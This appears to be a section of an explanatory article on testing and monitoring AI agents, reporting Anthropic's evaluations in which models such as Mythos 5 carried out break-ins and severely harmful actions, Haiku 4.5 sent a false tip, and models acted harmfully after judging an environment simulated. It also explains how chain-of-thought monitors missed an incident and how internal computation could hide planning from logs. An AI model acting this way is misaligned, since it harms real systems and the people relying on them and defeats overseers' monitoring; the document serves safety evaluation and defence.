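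Cutting every connection would make most agents useless, since people want them to search the web, send messages and edit files. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It describes secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers of defence, and argues that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail.

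### Testing the whole system

Tests that are short or only let a model write text reveal little about what it will do with tools. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but in close to zero by the time it published the package.

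Tests should therefore give a model the tools, permissions and time it will have in use, and include some tasks it can't complete within the rules. Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

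Safeguards belong in the test too, because users encounter the model with them in place. Anthropic studied three break-ins in depth. The classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 to detect hacking would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that guard autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

The models caused damage during tests, so the tools in a test should connect to copies of websites and servers instead of the real ones. But a model may then detect that its environment is artificial. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for the models' behaviour on real systems.

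### What leaves a record

Tool calls have the advantage that operators can record and search them later, as Anthropic did, but the record is useful only if somebody checks it in time. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, and Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. Software that can block an action as it happens avoids this delay, and Anthropic found that its newer live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the break-ins.

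When a network computes something internally, for example with a built-in calculator, it leaves no tool log. This hardly matters for a multiplication. It would matter more if designers gave a general language model a built-in computer that could run whole programs, because the model could then search through thousands of possible plans without writing any of them down. The model would still need a tool to carry out a plan, so the operator would still control what it could reach. But the operator would lose much of the evidence about what the model planned to do.

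Written reasoning is an imperfect substitute for that evidence. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event, and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into words, which gave weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. But these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning more.
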